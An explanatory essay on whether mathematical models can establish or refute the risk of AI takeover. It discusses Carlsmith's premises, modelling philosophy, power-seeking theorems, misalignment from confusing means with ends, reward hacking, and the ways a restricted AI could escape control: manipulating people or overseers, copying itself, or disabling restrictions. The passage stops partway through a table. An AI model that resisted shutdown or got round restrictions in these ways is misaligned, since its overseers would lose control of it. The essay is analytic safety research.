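# What kind of mathematical model could establish or refute the risk of AI takeover

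## The takeover claim and the demand for a model

AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. Some AI researchers consider it a serious danger, while others consider it a fantasy. Nobody has observed a takeover, so the case for expecting one rests largely on argument. Critics have asked proponents of that argument to state it mathematically.

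Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, made a much-discussed request for such a model in May 2023 on Russ Roberts's podcast, EconTalk. He said he had asked many well-informed people whether anyone had built an "actual mathematical model" of how AI would bring about the catastrophe they feared. He had found none, despite some twenty years of serious discussion. He contrasted this with Covid and climate change, where anyone can look at the models, judge them, and check them against data. He also had a political worry, according to the show's summary, which he relays in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023): people who fear AI are too willing to empower the state over a risk that is far from certain.

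He had already made this demand a month earlier on his blog, Marginal Revolution. In *This GPT-4 answer speaks for itself* (2023), he asked for a refereed paper in a leading science journal, with a formal model or calibration (numbers set from data or expert judgement) working toward the conclusion that the risk is fairly high. He reasoned that if the chance of catastrophe were 99 percent, or 80, or even 30, surely someone could model the basic mechanics and show how the parts fit together. He granted that the absence of such a paper does not make the claims wrong. He also linked three papers that he thought did not come close to meeting the demand, including Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which sets out the case for takeover risk as a series of premises.

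Richard Ngo, who worked on governance at OpenAI and had written another of the three, replied in a comment that Marginal Revolution (2023) reprinted. He agreed that alignment researchers (people who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend) had not tried hard enough to clarify their arguments in formal papers, but he doubted that a formal model would clarify much. He wanted to establish power-seeking AI as a credible scientific hypothesis, and he thought most people who found it credible would want it investigated whether they put the odds at 10 percent or 90. Cowen was asking how large the risk is, while Ngo was trying to show that the mechanism is credible, and a model could be useful for one of these purposes but useless for the other.

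Doubters are no longer the only people who want better theory. In 2026 the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman received a Fields Medal, gave up mathematical research for AI safety, and founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute. Gowers joined its advisory panel because he did not know how worried he ought to be, as he explains in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). Tsimerman admits that a treaty to slow AI down would probably do far more for safety than a better theoretical foundation would. Still, Gowers calculates that lowering the probability of extinction by 0.1 percent would save more than eight million lives in expectation.

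### What counts as a takeover

A model needs a definite event to model, and public discussion often lacks one. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, wonders what outcome could be similarly bad to extinction, and complains that "AI" is too vague to name a hazard. He suggests starting from a standard way of breaking a risk down:

R = H × E × V

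Here H is the probability of a hazard, E is the value of whatever is exposed to it, and V is how vulnerable that thing is. The formula is only a template, but it shows what is missing from a bare warning about "AI risk".

AI takeover differs from extinction, because people could go on living in a world that AI systems run, much as chimpanzees live in a world that humans run. It also excludes a dictator using obedient AI to seize a country, because a human would hold control. Takeover does not require a single dominant machine. Carlsmith points out that no one human or institution rules the world, yet chimpanzees are still disempowered. Many competing AI systems could disempower humanity in the same way. Takeover also does not require violence, because a system might gain most of its power by selling goods and services that people want.

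The word "lasting" excludes cases where an AI system steals money or seizes some infrastructure and people then shut it down. "Against human wishes" excludes a future in which people knowingly choose to share power with AI. Carlsmith's later essay *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* uses a slightly different test, under which a bad takeover flagrantly violates both human intentions and interests. If AI systems ruled well but people had never agreed to be ruled by them, that would be a takeover under the first test, though perhaps not a bad one under the second.

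### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith wrote his report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. It concerns systems with three properties, which he abbreviates to APS. They have advanced capabilities, meaning they outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. They plan, using a model of the world to choose actions that pursue their objectives. They are also strategically aware, meaning their model is good enough to represent the consequences of gaining or losing power over people. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, plans but lacks strategic awareness because it models only the game.

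His argument has six premises. Each assumes that all the earlier ones are true, and the date for the whole is 2070.

1. Possibility: it becomes possible, and financially feasible, to build APS systems.
2. Incentives: people have strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. Alignment difficulty: APS systems that would never seek power in unintended ways, on any input they meet in use, are much harder to build than systems that would do so but still look attractive enough to deploy.
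4. Power-seeking: some deployed systems do meet inputs on which they seek power in unintended ways, and the collective damage exceeds $1 trillion (in 2021 dollars).
5. Disempowerment: some of this power-seeking grows, in aggregate, until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. Catastrophe: that disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, which roughly means that it drastically reduces how good humanity's future could realistically be.

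Some of these premises are easy to misread. People can have an incentive to build APS systems without preferring them. Carlsmith notes that if the only tables anyone can make are flammable, people who want tables create an incentive to make flammable ones. On the alignment premise, he worries more about a system that does well on every test and then seeks power in circumstances that nobody tested. The premise does not concern products that fail visibly, such as a household robot that kills the cat, because those will not sell. Premise 4 could also be true and premise 5 false, since $1 trillion of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, and humanity might well get the problem under control after a shock of that size.

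The argument reaches takeover, as defined above, at premise 5. Premise 6 is a value judgement about takeover, so someone who expected AI rulers to create an excellent future could accept the first five premises and reject the sixth. Mathematics can do little to resolve that disagreement, but it can help more with the first five premises. These also fill in most of Benthall's template, since the first four describe the hazard and the fifth describes how vulnerable humanity is to it.

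Carlsmith does not think he has worded the premises precisely enough for a prediction market to settle them. He also warns that they describe only one route to takeover. A system might escape from a laboratory without anyone deploying it, or somebody might build one from curiosity with no strong incentive, so refuting one premise would defeat this argument but not necessarily rule out every path to takeover.

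The chain helps identify what a sceptic doubts. In July 2026 Cowen signed a statement that AI may become "radically more powerful" over the next ten years (reproduced in Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications*, 2026), so his doubts lie somewhere after premise 1. His more recent challenge, in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), is that worriers should buy options that pay out when markets fall. This tests whether they act on their conclusion but does not address the premises.

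### What a model is

A model is a simplified stand-in for some part of the world, which people study in order to learn about the real thing. The part of the world it stands for is its target. Since Cowen brought up Covid, the textbook model of an epidemic is a convenient example. Let s be the share of the population that can still catch a disease and i the share that is infectious. Then

ds/dt = −βsi

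di/dt = βsi − γi

In the model, susceptible people catch the disease at a rate that depends on how often they meet infectious people, and infectious people recover at a steady rate. The model's target is a real outbreak. Its parameters are β, how readily the disease spreads, and γ, how quickly people recover. Choosing their values to fit case counts is called calibration. Modellers deliberately treat everyone as equally likely to meet everyone else, as if there were no households, schools or borders, because this makes the problem simple enough to solve. A deliberate falsehood of this kind is called an idealisation, and whether it does any harm depends on what one wants to learn.

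Suppose an infectious person recovers after five days on average (γ = 0.2 per day) and β is 0.4 per day. Early in the outbreak, when s is close to 1, infections grow at β − γ, or 20 percent a day. The ratio β/γ is 2, so each case causes two more.

Cowen once suggested what a comparable model of takeover should include. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, had argued that natural selection probably favours AIs over humans, and he put the probability of doom above 80 percent. In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), Cowen objected that evolutionary biology and economics have many models of such processes, and asked why Hendrycks had not built one. He wanted the model to reflect that people keep and recommend the AIs that please them, so selection should favour pleasing AIs, for a while at least. He also wanted it to reflect that people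 can offer an AI terms that reward good results, as an employer does with a worker whose effort is hard to observe. If the AIs do no work even then, people may stop investing in them.

Both suggestions bear on premises 3 and 4, and both contain idealisations of their own. An AI that pleases its users does not necessarily serve their interests, and a contract disciplines a worker only while the employer can enforce it. Cowen partly concedes this with his qualifier "at least for some while". A model could include the length of that period as a parameter, and the conclusion would then depend on its value. Verbal arguments tend to leave such quantities unstated, which is a good reason to want models even when nobody can calibrate them.

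Viruses do not plan, so epidemic equations also leave out planning, which takeover models often need to include. Carlsmith remarks that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but does not try to resist cleanup, whereas a power-seeking agent would work against the people trying to stop it.

Researchers have approached the premises with quite different kinds of mathematics:

| Kind of model | The question it addresses | Premises it mainly bears on |
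|---|---|---|
| Theorems | Do most goals give a capable agent reason to gather power? | 3 and 4 |
| Games | What do machines, overseers and rival developers do when each responds to the others? | 2, 3 and 4 |
| Growth forecasts | How soon, and how quickly, does AI become capable enough to be dangerous? | 1 and 5 |
| Probability trees | How likely is the whole chain, given a probability for each link? | All six |
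| Simulations | If humans and AI systems contest control, who ends up with it? | 5 |
| Calculations meant to exclude a danger | Does some physical, economic or logical limit make a link impossible? | Whichever link the limit would break |

Answering the question in one row rarely answers the question in another. For example, a game might show that rival companies gain by cutting corners on safety, but Carlsmith warns that such a game differs from "the concrete mess of social and political reality". Drug companies also profit from being first, but they have not raced to the bottom on safety, possibly because regulators and courts stop them.

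### Four conclusions, and what would refute them

"AI takeover is a real risk" can mean at least four things: that takeover can happen, that it tends to happen under stated conditions, that it has a given probability, or that it will happen by a given date. Each needs different support, and refuting one may not refute the others.

A possibility result shows that something can happen, and a single example is enough to establish one. Running the epidemic equations once with β = 0.4 and γ = 0.2 shows that those conditions can produce an epidemic, but not that any real disease meets them. Carlsmith gives an informal counterpart for AI, in which scientists breed chimpanzees cleverer than people. The chimpanzees design vaccines and win elections for whoever employs them, so more and more people use them, until some of the chimpanzees get an opportunity to seize power. Refuting the claim that takeover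 can happen is very hard, because the critic has to show that no AI system anyone could build would ever take over. That requires a proof or a physical limit that applies to all such systems. Finding a mistake in one story rules out only that story, and the lack of a published model doesn't rule out takeover.

A claim about stated conditions covers more cases. If nobody in a population is immune, infections in the epidemic model grow whenever β exceeds γ, whatever the exact values. This is a conditional result, meaning that it holds if its assumptions do. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophical reply to Hendrycks, accepts a similar conditional. If superintelligent AIs "go feral", reproducing without human supervision and competing in a truly Darwinian way, they could gravely endanger human societies. The paper doubts that selection will favour selfish AIs while intelligent humans plan the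 process. That is a doubt about whether the condition will be met, so it does not refute the conditional. Refuting it would require cases where the condition is met but the danger does not follow. If the claim is about what usually happens, there must be enough such cases to show that the danger usually does not follow.

A model needs further inputs to give a probability. In a version of the epidemic model that includes chance, a single case starts a large outbreak with probability 1 − γ/β, which is one half for the numbers above. This formula assumes that β and γ are known. For a new disease, one would also need to estimate how likely different values are, and for AI there is no record of past takeovers to estimate from. Carlsmith's figure of about 5 percent by 2070, which he later raised to above 10 percent, is a judgement made without such a record.

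A single event can never contradict such a figure, but it can count heavily against it. Suppose one forecaster gives takeover a 99 percent chance by 2035 and another gives it 5 percent. If 2035 passes without a takeover, the first had given that outcome a probability of 0.01 and the second 0.95, so the evidence favours the second by 95 to 1. If the estimates were instead 5 percent and 0.1 percent, the same outcome would favour the lower one by only 0.999 to 0.95, or about 1.05 to 1, and would barely help us choose between them. A critic of a moderate estimate therefore has to challenge the probability of some link or the way the estimate combines the links.

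A dated prediction is the easiest to refute, because one can wait for the date to pass. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, told the television journalist Anderson Cooper that the human species might not be here in five years. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, answered that this would not happen by 2030. Even if Marcus is right, AI could still take over in 2045, or take over earlier and leave people alive. Coxon also said "might", so how strongly humanity's survival would count against his claim depends on the probability he had in mind.

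Critics can challenge a forecast without waiting for its date by showing that one of its steps would take too long. In the epidemic model, infections growing at 20 percent a day take about 35 days to rise a thousandfold, so a forecast of that rise within a week is wrong. Carlsmith lists some possible delays for AI. An AI system that needed far more computing power might have to manufacture chips, in factories that cost billions of dollars and take time to build, and some of its research might have to wait for physical experiments. Delays like these could refute a forecast for 2030, unless the AI system could rent or steal the computers it needed.

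## What a model can show and what it must contain

Every model of AI takeover leaves out almost everything about the real world, so a critic can always point to something missing. The same is true of models in ecology and economics, and philosophers of science have spent decades working out which omissions ruin a model and which are harmless.

### Generality, realism and precision

Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, suggested that an ecological model that left nothing out might need 100 simultaneous equations with hundreds of parameters, some of which would take a lifetime to measure. The computers of the day could not have solved the equations, and the solution would have been too complicated to mean anything to a reader, so ecologists simplify. They want their models to be general (covering many different systems), realistic (true to how those systems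 work) and precise (yielding exact predictions), but Levins thought they could not maximise all three at once.

Fishery biologists gave up generality. They measured the few quantities that mattered for one species over a short period, and got numerical predictions they could test. Physicists who moved into biology tended to give up realism, writing equations that covered many species but ignored such matters as age and time lags. Levins preferred to give up precision. He assumed only that some curve rises or falls, and predicted only comparisons, such as that a quantity is larger in the tropics than in temperate regions.

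*A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building* (Orzack and Sober 1993) objects that no such trade-off is necessary, because in some cases these qualities cannot vary independently. *Complex Systems, Trade-Offs, and Theoretical Population Biology* (Odenbaugh 2003) defends Levins by reading his point as a practical one about people of limited ability studying complicated systems. Even this practical point matters for AI, because Cowen asked for a formal model or a calibration, and on Levins's view a paper that does one of these well will probably do the other badly. For instance, the theorems about power-seeking are exact and cover a vast range of goals, but the worlds they describe are very simple.

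Whether a simplification is legitimate also depends on the question. The founders of population genetics assumed that environments never change, though they knew this was false, because they wanted to find out whether weak natural selection could account for evolution. If the strength of selection varies between 0.001 and 0.01, its effects will lie somewhere between those of the two constant values, so they could leave the variation out. Later biologists who wanted to know how species adapt to changing surroundings could not make the same assumption.

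Wendy Parker, a philosopher who works on climate models, developed this idea into a test she calls adequacy for purpose. She asks whether a model is good enough for a particular use by particular people, rather than how closely it resembles its target overall. The epidemic model in which everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else is adequate for explaining why outbreaks end before everybody has caught the disease. If each case initially causes two more, infections start to fall once fewer than half the population can still catch the disease. The model cannot help anyone decide which school to close, because it does not represent individual schools.

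### Schelling's checkerboard

If the aim is only to show that something can happen, a very unrealistic model can be enough. The economist Thomas Schelling gave a famous example in 1978 using pennies, dimes and a grid of 64 squares. The coins stand for people from two groups, and some squares stay empty. A person is content if at least a third of their neighbours belong to their own group, so someone with eight neighbours needs only three from that group. Anyone who is discontented moves to the nearest empty square where they would be content, which may make the people around them discontented. The moves continue until everyone is content.

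Sugden (2000), in *Credible Worlds*, followed these instructions on a computer and confirmed Schelling's finding that the coins tend strongly to sort into sharply separated blocks. This refutes a claim that had seemed obvious to many people, that a sharply divided city must result from deliberate policy or from residents who want to live apart. The instructions give no coin so extreme a preference. Schelling was cautious about what else he had established. He thought such exercises could discredit claims that begin "It stands to reason that" and could persuade us that "certain mechanisms could work".

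Sugden, an economist himself, thinks Schelling was also trying to explain segregation in real cities. Schelling describes how players at a baseball training camp choose their cafeteria tables, and Sugden thinks this material only makes sense as an attempt to persuade us that real people have the mild preferences the model assumes. We can't deduce what happens in a real city from coins on a checkerboard, however, so the explanation needs an inductive leap. Sugden compares it to the leap we make when we see segregation in Baltimore and Philadelphia and expect it in Cleveland too. He treats the checkerboard as one more city, though an imaginary one, and thinks we can rely on it to the extent that we find it credible. He means credible in the way a realistic novel is, where the characters never existed but behave as people like them would.

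Other philosophers disagree about what the checkerboard is. Mäki sees it as something like a laboratory experiment, in which Schelling isolates a real causal connection between preferences and where people live by assuming away zoning, collective action and large differences in income. Sugden doubts this because he cannot think what one would remove from a real city, such as Norwich, to leave a checkerboard. Grüne-Yanoff, in *Appraising Models Nonrepresentationally*, holds that many models have no established connection to any actual target and describe merely possible processes. He has argued that we can still learn from such a model, because it can change how confident we are that something is impossible or that some cause is necessary.

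On any of these views, someone who wants to explain segregation in Detroit still has to find out what its residents want. Similarly, a toy model in which a machine with a harmless-looking goal seizes control could discredit the claim that a machine will not seek power unless told to. Showing that any real AI system works like the machine in the model would require separate evidence about real systems.

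### When different models agree

A result from a single toy model might depend on one of the model's false assumptions. Levins proposed building several models of the same thing, each with different false assumptions, and checking whether they give the same result. "Hence our truth is the intersection of independent lies," he wrote. Philosophers call this method robustness analysis.

Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, explains it with a model of predators and prey. Let V be the number of prey and P the number of predators. Then

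dV/dt = rV − aVP

dP/dt = abVP − mP

In the Lotka-Volterra model, prey multiply at a rate r, and each predator catches them at a rate of a times the number of prey. Predators produce b offspring for each prey caught and die at a rate m. Averaged over time, there are r/a predators and m/(ab) prey. With r = 0.5, m = 0.2, a = 0.01 and b = 0.1, that makes 50 predators and 200 prey. If a farmer sprays a pesticide that harms both species, lowering r to 0.4 and raising m to 0.3, the averages become 40 predators and 300 prey. The pesticide therefore increases the average number of prey, a result ecologists call the Volterra principle.

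Other features of the model deserve less trust. Its populations rise and fall in regular cycles forever, but these cycles vanish if the modeller adds a limit K on how many prey the land can support. The Volterra principle still holds with this limit. With K = 1,000, the same pesticide changes the averages from 40 predators and 200 prey to 28 predators and 300 prey. The principle also holds if predators can eat only so much at a time.

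When many varied models share a result, the modeller looks for the structure that produces it, works out what that structure corresponds to in nature, and then searches for conditions under which the structure no longer produces the result. The conclusion is therefore conditional. For example, if prey growth mostly controls the number of predators, and predator deaths mostly control the number of prey, then, other things being equal, a general pesticide will favour the prey.

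Orzack and Sober objected that agreement among models is not evidence. As Weisberg reports their argument, a result that follows from every model in a set must be true if at least one of the models is true. But modellers use robustness analysis when they think all their models are false, and false models can agree on something false. Weisberg replies that the analysis supports only a conditional claim, that a system with the right structure will show the result if nothing else overrides it. Applying this claim to lynxes and hares requires checking that they have that structure and that nothing else overrides it.

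In 2025, Orzack, Sober and a colleague published a new version of the objection, which Lehtinen answers in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*. He concedes that agreement among models is not empirical evidence by itself. But he argues that when modellers derive a result without some assumption, they learn that they did not need it, and so have more reason to credit the assumptions that remain. Observations that support those remaining assumptions then indirectly support the result too. This seems a fair settlement, and it limits what a set of takeover models could achieve. Suppose ten of them agree, and all ten contain an AI that pursues one fixed goal for years. Their agreement is no evidence that anyone will build such an AI, but a sceptic who reads them will know which assumption to attack.

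Some results do not survive even a small change. Levins's example is the claim that species which reproduce faster have smaller populations on average. He notes that one can derive it from the standard equation for a population x whose surroundings can support K individuals:

dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K

But the result can reverse if outside predators also remove a steady share p of the population. If K stays fixed, the population settles at K(1 − p/r). With K = 1,000 and p = 0.1, doubling r from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the population from 500 to 750.

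A biologist who left predators out of a population model could measure the growth rate r and the carrying capacity K perfectly and still get the wrong answer, because the equation has the wrong form. Structural uncertainty is doubt about the form of a model's equations rather than the values of their parameters. It is a serious problem for models of takeover because there is no agreed set of equations to start from, and calibrating a model more carefully does not reduce it.

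### Mistaking means for ends

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a possibility result for AI that is even smaller than Schelling's. In its opening example, an AI assistant watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may like the taste of vegetables, or she may dislike it and eat them for her health. An assistant that cannot tell which is true will confuse a means with an end.

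Their model is a Markov decision process, in which an agent moves between states and collects a reward in each. It has three states. The common state gives a reward of 0, the means gives −1 because it is a chore, and the goal gives a large reward M. At each step the agent chooses to move or stay. If it moves from the common state, it reaches the means with a small probability ε and otherwise stays there. Moving from the means always takes it to the goal, and from the goal it always returns to the common state.

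Marklund and colleagues use M = 20 and ε = 1/15 in their diagrams. With these values, an agent that always moves spends an average of 15 steps in the common state, one at the means and one at the goal. The round trip takes 17 steps on average and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 1.12 per step, the highest possible rate. The worst policy is to go to the means and stay there forever, earning −1 per step.

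The means has a low reward but a high value, where a state's value counts everything the agent can expect to earn afterwards, relative to the best long-run average. If we set the value of the common state at 0, the means has a value of about 16.8 and the goal about 18.9. Now suppose the designers train the agent on a proxy that mixes reward and value:

proxy = (1 − β) × reward + β × value

Here β measures how far the designers have confused means with ends. The agent will do whatever earns the highest average proxy:

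| β | Proxy per step for staying at the means | Proxy per step for the round trip | What the agent does | True reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 1.12 | Makes the round trip | 1.12 |
| 0.10 | 0.78 | 1.22 | Makes the round trip | 1.12 |
| 0.15 | 1.66 | 1.26 | Stays at the means | −1.00 |

Nothing goes wrong with 10 percent confusion, but with 15 percent the agent does as badly as it can. The goal still gives far more reward than the means, but reaching it commits the agent to another long wait, while the means now gives a little reward at every step. The threshold that Marklund and colleagues derive in a longer version of the paper puts the switch at a β of about 0.13. If the goal is larger and harder to reach, with M = 1,000 and ε = 1/1,000, about 0.2 percent confusion is enough to cause the switch. Their main theorem is that any fixed degree of confusion, however slight,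 leads to the worst outcome once M is large enough and ε small enough.

Careful designers could make this mistake. Developers often train AI systems on a reward function learned from people's choices, and people choose options partly for what those options lead to. Marklund and colleagues analyse a standard learning method that assumes people care only about the rewards they can see in each option. They suppose instead that people compare single steps and take future prospects into account. Given unlimited data covering every state, the method then learns the value function and treats it as the reward, so β = 1. In the three-state process with ε = 1/15, this produces the worst outcome whenever M is above about 1.08.

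The example shows that an AI whose goal is nearly right can still behave in ways that are far from right. It does not show how often real systems go wrong in this way. The theorem about slight confusion covers only this process, and Marklund and colleagues expect that real reward functions will rarely be an exact mixture of reward and value. They suspect that the problem arises wherever an agent can seldom revisit states with high reward but can easily stay in states with low reward and high value. In Weisberg's terms, this is a guess at the structure behind the result, and they leave a more general theorem to future work. The kind of error also matters. They cite research by Knox and others on a learned reward that reflects how good each action is compared with the best one available. If the reward captures this exactly, the best policy does not change, although agents trained on approximations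 of it did poorly in experiments.

There is some evidence that the mechanism operates outside the model. In 2018 Ibarz and colleagues used a learned reward function to train an agent to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player has to cross a ladder to get a key. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there, apparently because the learned function gave high reward for getting closer to the key. Marklund and colleagues speculate that something similar could happen with shutdown. If people want an AI to shut down, steps towards shutdown are a means to that end, and an AI rewarded for those steps might stay on to keep collecting the reward.

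None of this amounts to a takeover. The three-state process contains no people, so the agent can't disempower anyone, and no overseer might notice the problem and correct the reward. Carlsmith's premise about alignment concerns systems that look good enough to deploy. A model of such systems would need at least a testing stage that a badly aligned agent could pass.

### What a model of extinction would need

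In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) ask how much a model must contain before it can help us judge an argument for extinction. They explain their method with a story in which Alice has built a rocket that she is sure will land on the Moon. Bob says it will miss because it is pointing at where the Moon is now, and the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket arrives. Alice and Bob agree to settle the matter with a model.

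A fully realistic model may be beyond them, especially if nobody in their world has invented calculus. But they can rule out bad models by checking whether they include what Bob's argument depends on: the direction of the rocket and the Moon, the Moon's motion, and the time the rocket takes to arrive. A model with a stationary Moon can't test his argument, however accurate it is about fuel. A model can meet these requirements and still be inadequate. For example, one that left out the Moon's diameter couldn't show whether a slightly misaimed rocket would still hit.

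They want to test the hypothesis that virtually any goal will result in human extinction if an AI pursues it to the extreme. They call this the weak version of Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, after the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. It is weak because it concerns unlimited optimisation, which may never be achievable. They take no position on whether the hypothesis is true. Extinction is narrower than takeover, but arguments for the two share many steps.

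Their version of the argument runs as follows. People cannot state their values perfectly, because ideas such as happiness or being alive are hard to define in terms of basic physics. An AI with a misstated goal will have reason to disrupt its environment, since almost anything can serve as a resource. Enough disruption would kill everyone, because people depend on their environment. An AI might also kill people first to stop them from objecting. Finally, restrictions will not hold a sufficiently powerful AI, which could get around them in at least four ways. Kovarik and colleagues derive a necessary condition from each step:

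| Step in the argument | What a model needs in order to test it | A model that fails |
|---|---|---|
| People state their values imperfectly | The things people care about are not basic building blocks of the model | An agent with two actions, labelled "help" and "harm" |
| Misstated goals reward disruption | Agents can alter or dismantle almost everything | Gather Town, a virtual conference venue full of inert objects |
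| Extreme disruption kills everyone | Some outcomes represent human extinction | A boat-racing game in which the worst outcome is a crash |
| The AI acts through others | Other agents or powerful processes react flexibly to what it does | *The Sims*, whose characters are too inflexible |
| The AI acts through copies or tools | The agent can copy itself | A simulated world too small to hold a second copy |
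| The AI disables its restrictions | Every restriction exists inside the environment | A thought experiment in which the AI's goal sits outside the universe |
| The AI does something unforeseen | The environment has dynamics its designer did not know about | A simulation whose designers count exploiting a bug as cheating |

A model needs to meet only one of the last four conditions, since one way around the restrictions is enough.

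Two further requirements apply whatever the argument. First, the modeller must have tried to make the model accurate. Nobody designed chess to be an accurate model of medieval war, so we can't learn anything about battles from the fact that its pieces "die". Second, for a rigorous proof, the model must be solvable, meaning that an outstanding team of experts should be able to find a near-optimal strategy for each goal of interest and prove that it is near-optimal. Simple Markov decision processes and some variants of poker meet this standard, but the real world does not, and neither would a complete simulation of it that ran on Newtonian physics.

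These requirements conflict. The three-state process of Marklund and colleagues is easy to solve, but its goal is a basic building block with a reward attached, the agent cannot dismantle anything, and nobody in it can die. A perfect simulation of the Earth would include everything the argument mentions, but no one could solve it. Kovarik and colleagues think that each condition adds complexity, so a model that met them all might be too complicated for proofs. Experiments could replace proofs, but they might require building increasingly powerful AI, which would create the danger they were meant to assess. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that current scientific methods might be unable to determine whether AI poses a risk of extinction.

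### Splitting the problem

They also mention that it may be possible to divide the question into independent parts and study each with a manageable model. This works well in the rocket story. Alice can calculate how long her rocket takes without knowing anything about the Moon's orbit, and the flight time is all Bob needs from her model to work out how far the Moon moves in that time. The Moon travels at about one kilometre per second, so during a three-day flight it covers some 260,000 kilometres, or about 75 times its own width.

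A model must meet all the conditions in the table only if it is meant to test the entire argument at once. To study whether an AI could escape its restrictions by copying itself, a researcher needs an environment in which programs can copy themselves, but doesn't need to derive human happiness from physics. This fits Levins's view that a satisfactory theory is usually a cluster of models, some of which explain the quantities that others take as given.

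Marklund and colleagues have in effect built a small cluster of this kind. Their account of how people choose yields a value for β, and the three-state process takes that value as given and shows what the agent will do. As Levins also foresaw, linking models through a single summary number discards information about whatever produced the number. β describes one kind of error, and a reward function that was wrong in some other way would need a different summary and perhaps a different model.

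Splitting the problem works for the rocket because the Moon does not react to it, whereas people and AI systems react to each other. Kovarik and colleagues imagine a robot that its makers have told to stay inside a chalk circle. It could talk a person into acting for it, build a helper from its own parts, rub out the chalk, or discover some unforeseen trick for manipulating its overseer. Whether it tries any of these depends on its goal, and whether it succeeds depends on what its makers expect and how closely they watch. The makers may decide how closely to watch after seeing how it behaves. Studying the chalk alone would miss most of this. Kovarik and colleagues also point out that restrictions, like goals, are hard to state without loopholes, so a model of bad goals and a model of failed restrictions might describe the same weakness twice.

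Their case for pessimism is weaker on solvability. They infer from examples, without proof, that a model rich enough to test the argument must be unsolvable, and say only that this seems possible. Their standard is also stricter than some purposes require. A theorist can show that a goal favours disruption by proving that some disruptive strategy beats every harmless one, without finding the best strategy, much as a chess player can prove that a position is lost without solving chess. What experts can prove also changes over time, as it would for Alice and Bob if somebody invented calculus.

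Small models can also settle more when used against the argument than when used for it. As with Carlsmith's premises, refuting one main step is enough to defeat the argument, and a critic could do that without a complete model. The step about restrictions is harder to refute, because the critic would have to rule out all four escape routes and any others no one has thought of, while a defender needs only one to stay open. A defender of the whole argument has to establish every step and show that the steps all hold at once when people and AI systems react to each other.

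Even a complete proof would establish only that disaster follows from unlimited optimisation. Kovarik and colleagues distinguish this from a quantitative version of the law, which would estimate how much optimisation it takes to cause harm and how that amount depends on the goal. An AI system in 2030 or 2040 will have finite capability, so a model meant to give a date or a probability would also need that estimate.

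## Power-seeking theorems for reward-maximising agents

Marklund and colleagues showed that one badly specified goal can make an agent behave badly. Arguments for takeover risk usually need a broader claim, that many different goals would lead a capable agent to seek power. This claim applies instrumental convergence, the thesis that certain means, such as survival and resources, serve almost any final goal. In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued that even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off and try to break into other machines unless its designers took special precautions (quoted in Clark, *The Veto Variable*, 2026). Sceptics replied that such fears project human instincts onto machines.

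Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to clarify the dispute with mathematics in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019; published version 2021), which contains the best-known power-seeking theorems. These theorems prove that, for most goals in a defined set, agents prefer actions that keep more options open.

### States, visits and power

Turner and colleagues study Markov decision processes without specifying the rewards, so that they can ask what behaviour an environment favours across many possible rewards. In a small example that illustrates their argument, an agent stands at a fork. If it goes left, it shuts down permanently. If it goes right, it enters a room with three places, A, B and C, and can never return to the fork. It starts at A, and at each step it can stay where it is or move to either of the other places.

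A policy is a rule that gives the agent an action in every state. Rewards count for less the later they arrive: the agent multiplies a reward t steps away by γ^t, where the discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. An agent with γ close to 1 is patient. Each policy produces a visit distribution, which lists the discounted number of visits the agent will make to each state. With γ = 0.9 the visits always add up to 10:

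| Policy | Fork | Off | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Enter and stay at A | 1 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Enter, move to B and stay there | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 8.1 | 0 |
| Enter and alternate between A and B | 1 | 0 | 4.7 | 4.3 | 0 |

A policy's value is the sum, over all states, of the visits to each state multiplied by that state's reward. Alternating between A and B can never be the single best policy, because the agent would do at least as well by settling in whichever state has the higher reward. Turner and colleagues can therefore ignore such policies in several of their results. They measure the agent's options at state s by F(s), the set of all visit distributions available from s.

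They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Let R be a reward function, which assigns a reward to each state, and let V*(s, γ) be the value of the best policy from s under R. Then

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over R of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent collects that reward for being in s, whatever it does next. The factor in front turns the total into an amount per step, which keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

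Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent that is off gets the off state's reward, which averages 1/2, so its power is 1/2. An agent in the room can pick the best of three places, and the highest of three such rewards averages 3/4, so its power is 3/4. In a room with 1,000 places, its power would be 1000/1001.

These figures depend on which rewards we average over. If we were certain that the agent was rewarded only for being off, the off state would have the most power. For a general result, Turner and colleagues needed a claim that holds whatever we believe about the agent's rewards.

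### Counting the rewards

Their solution is to take any set of rewards and consider every way of rearranging it among the states. Suppose the rewards are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and we assign one each to off, A, B and C. (The reward at the fork can't affect the choice, so we can leave it out.) There are 24 assignments. Per step, and allowing for discounting, shutting down earns the off reward, while going right earns

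(1 − γ) × (reward at A) + γ × (best reward in the room)

Comparing the two for each assignment gives these counts:

| Discount rate | Assignments that favour shutting down | Assignments that favour the room |
|---|---|---|
| γ near 0 | 12 | 12 |
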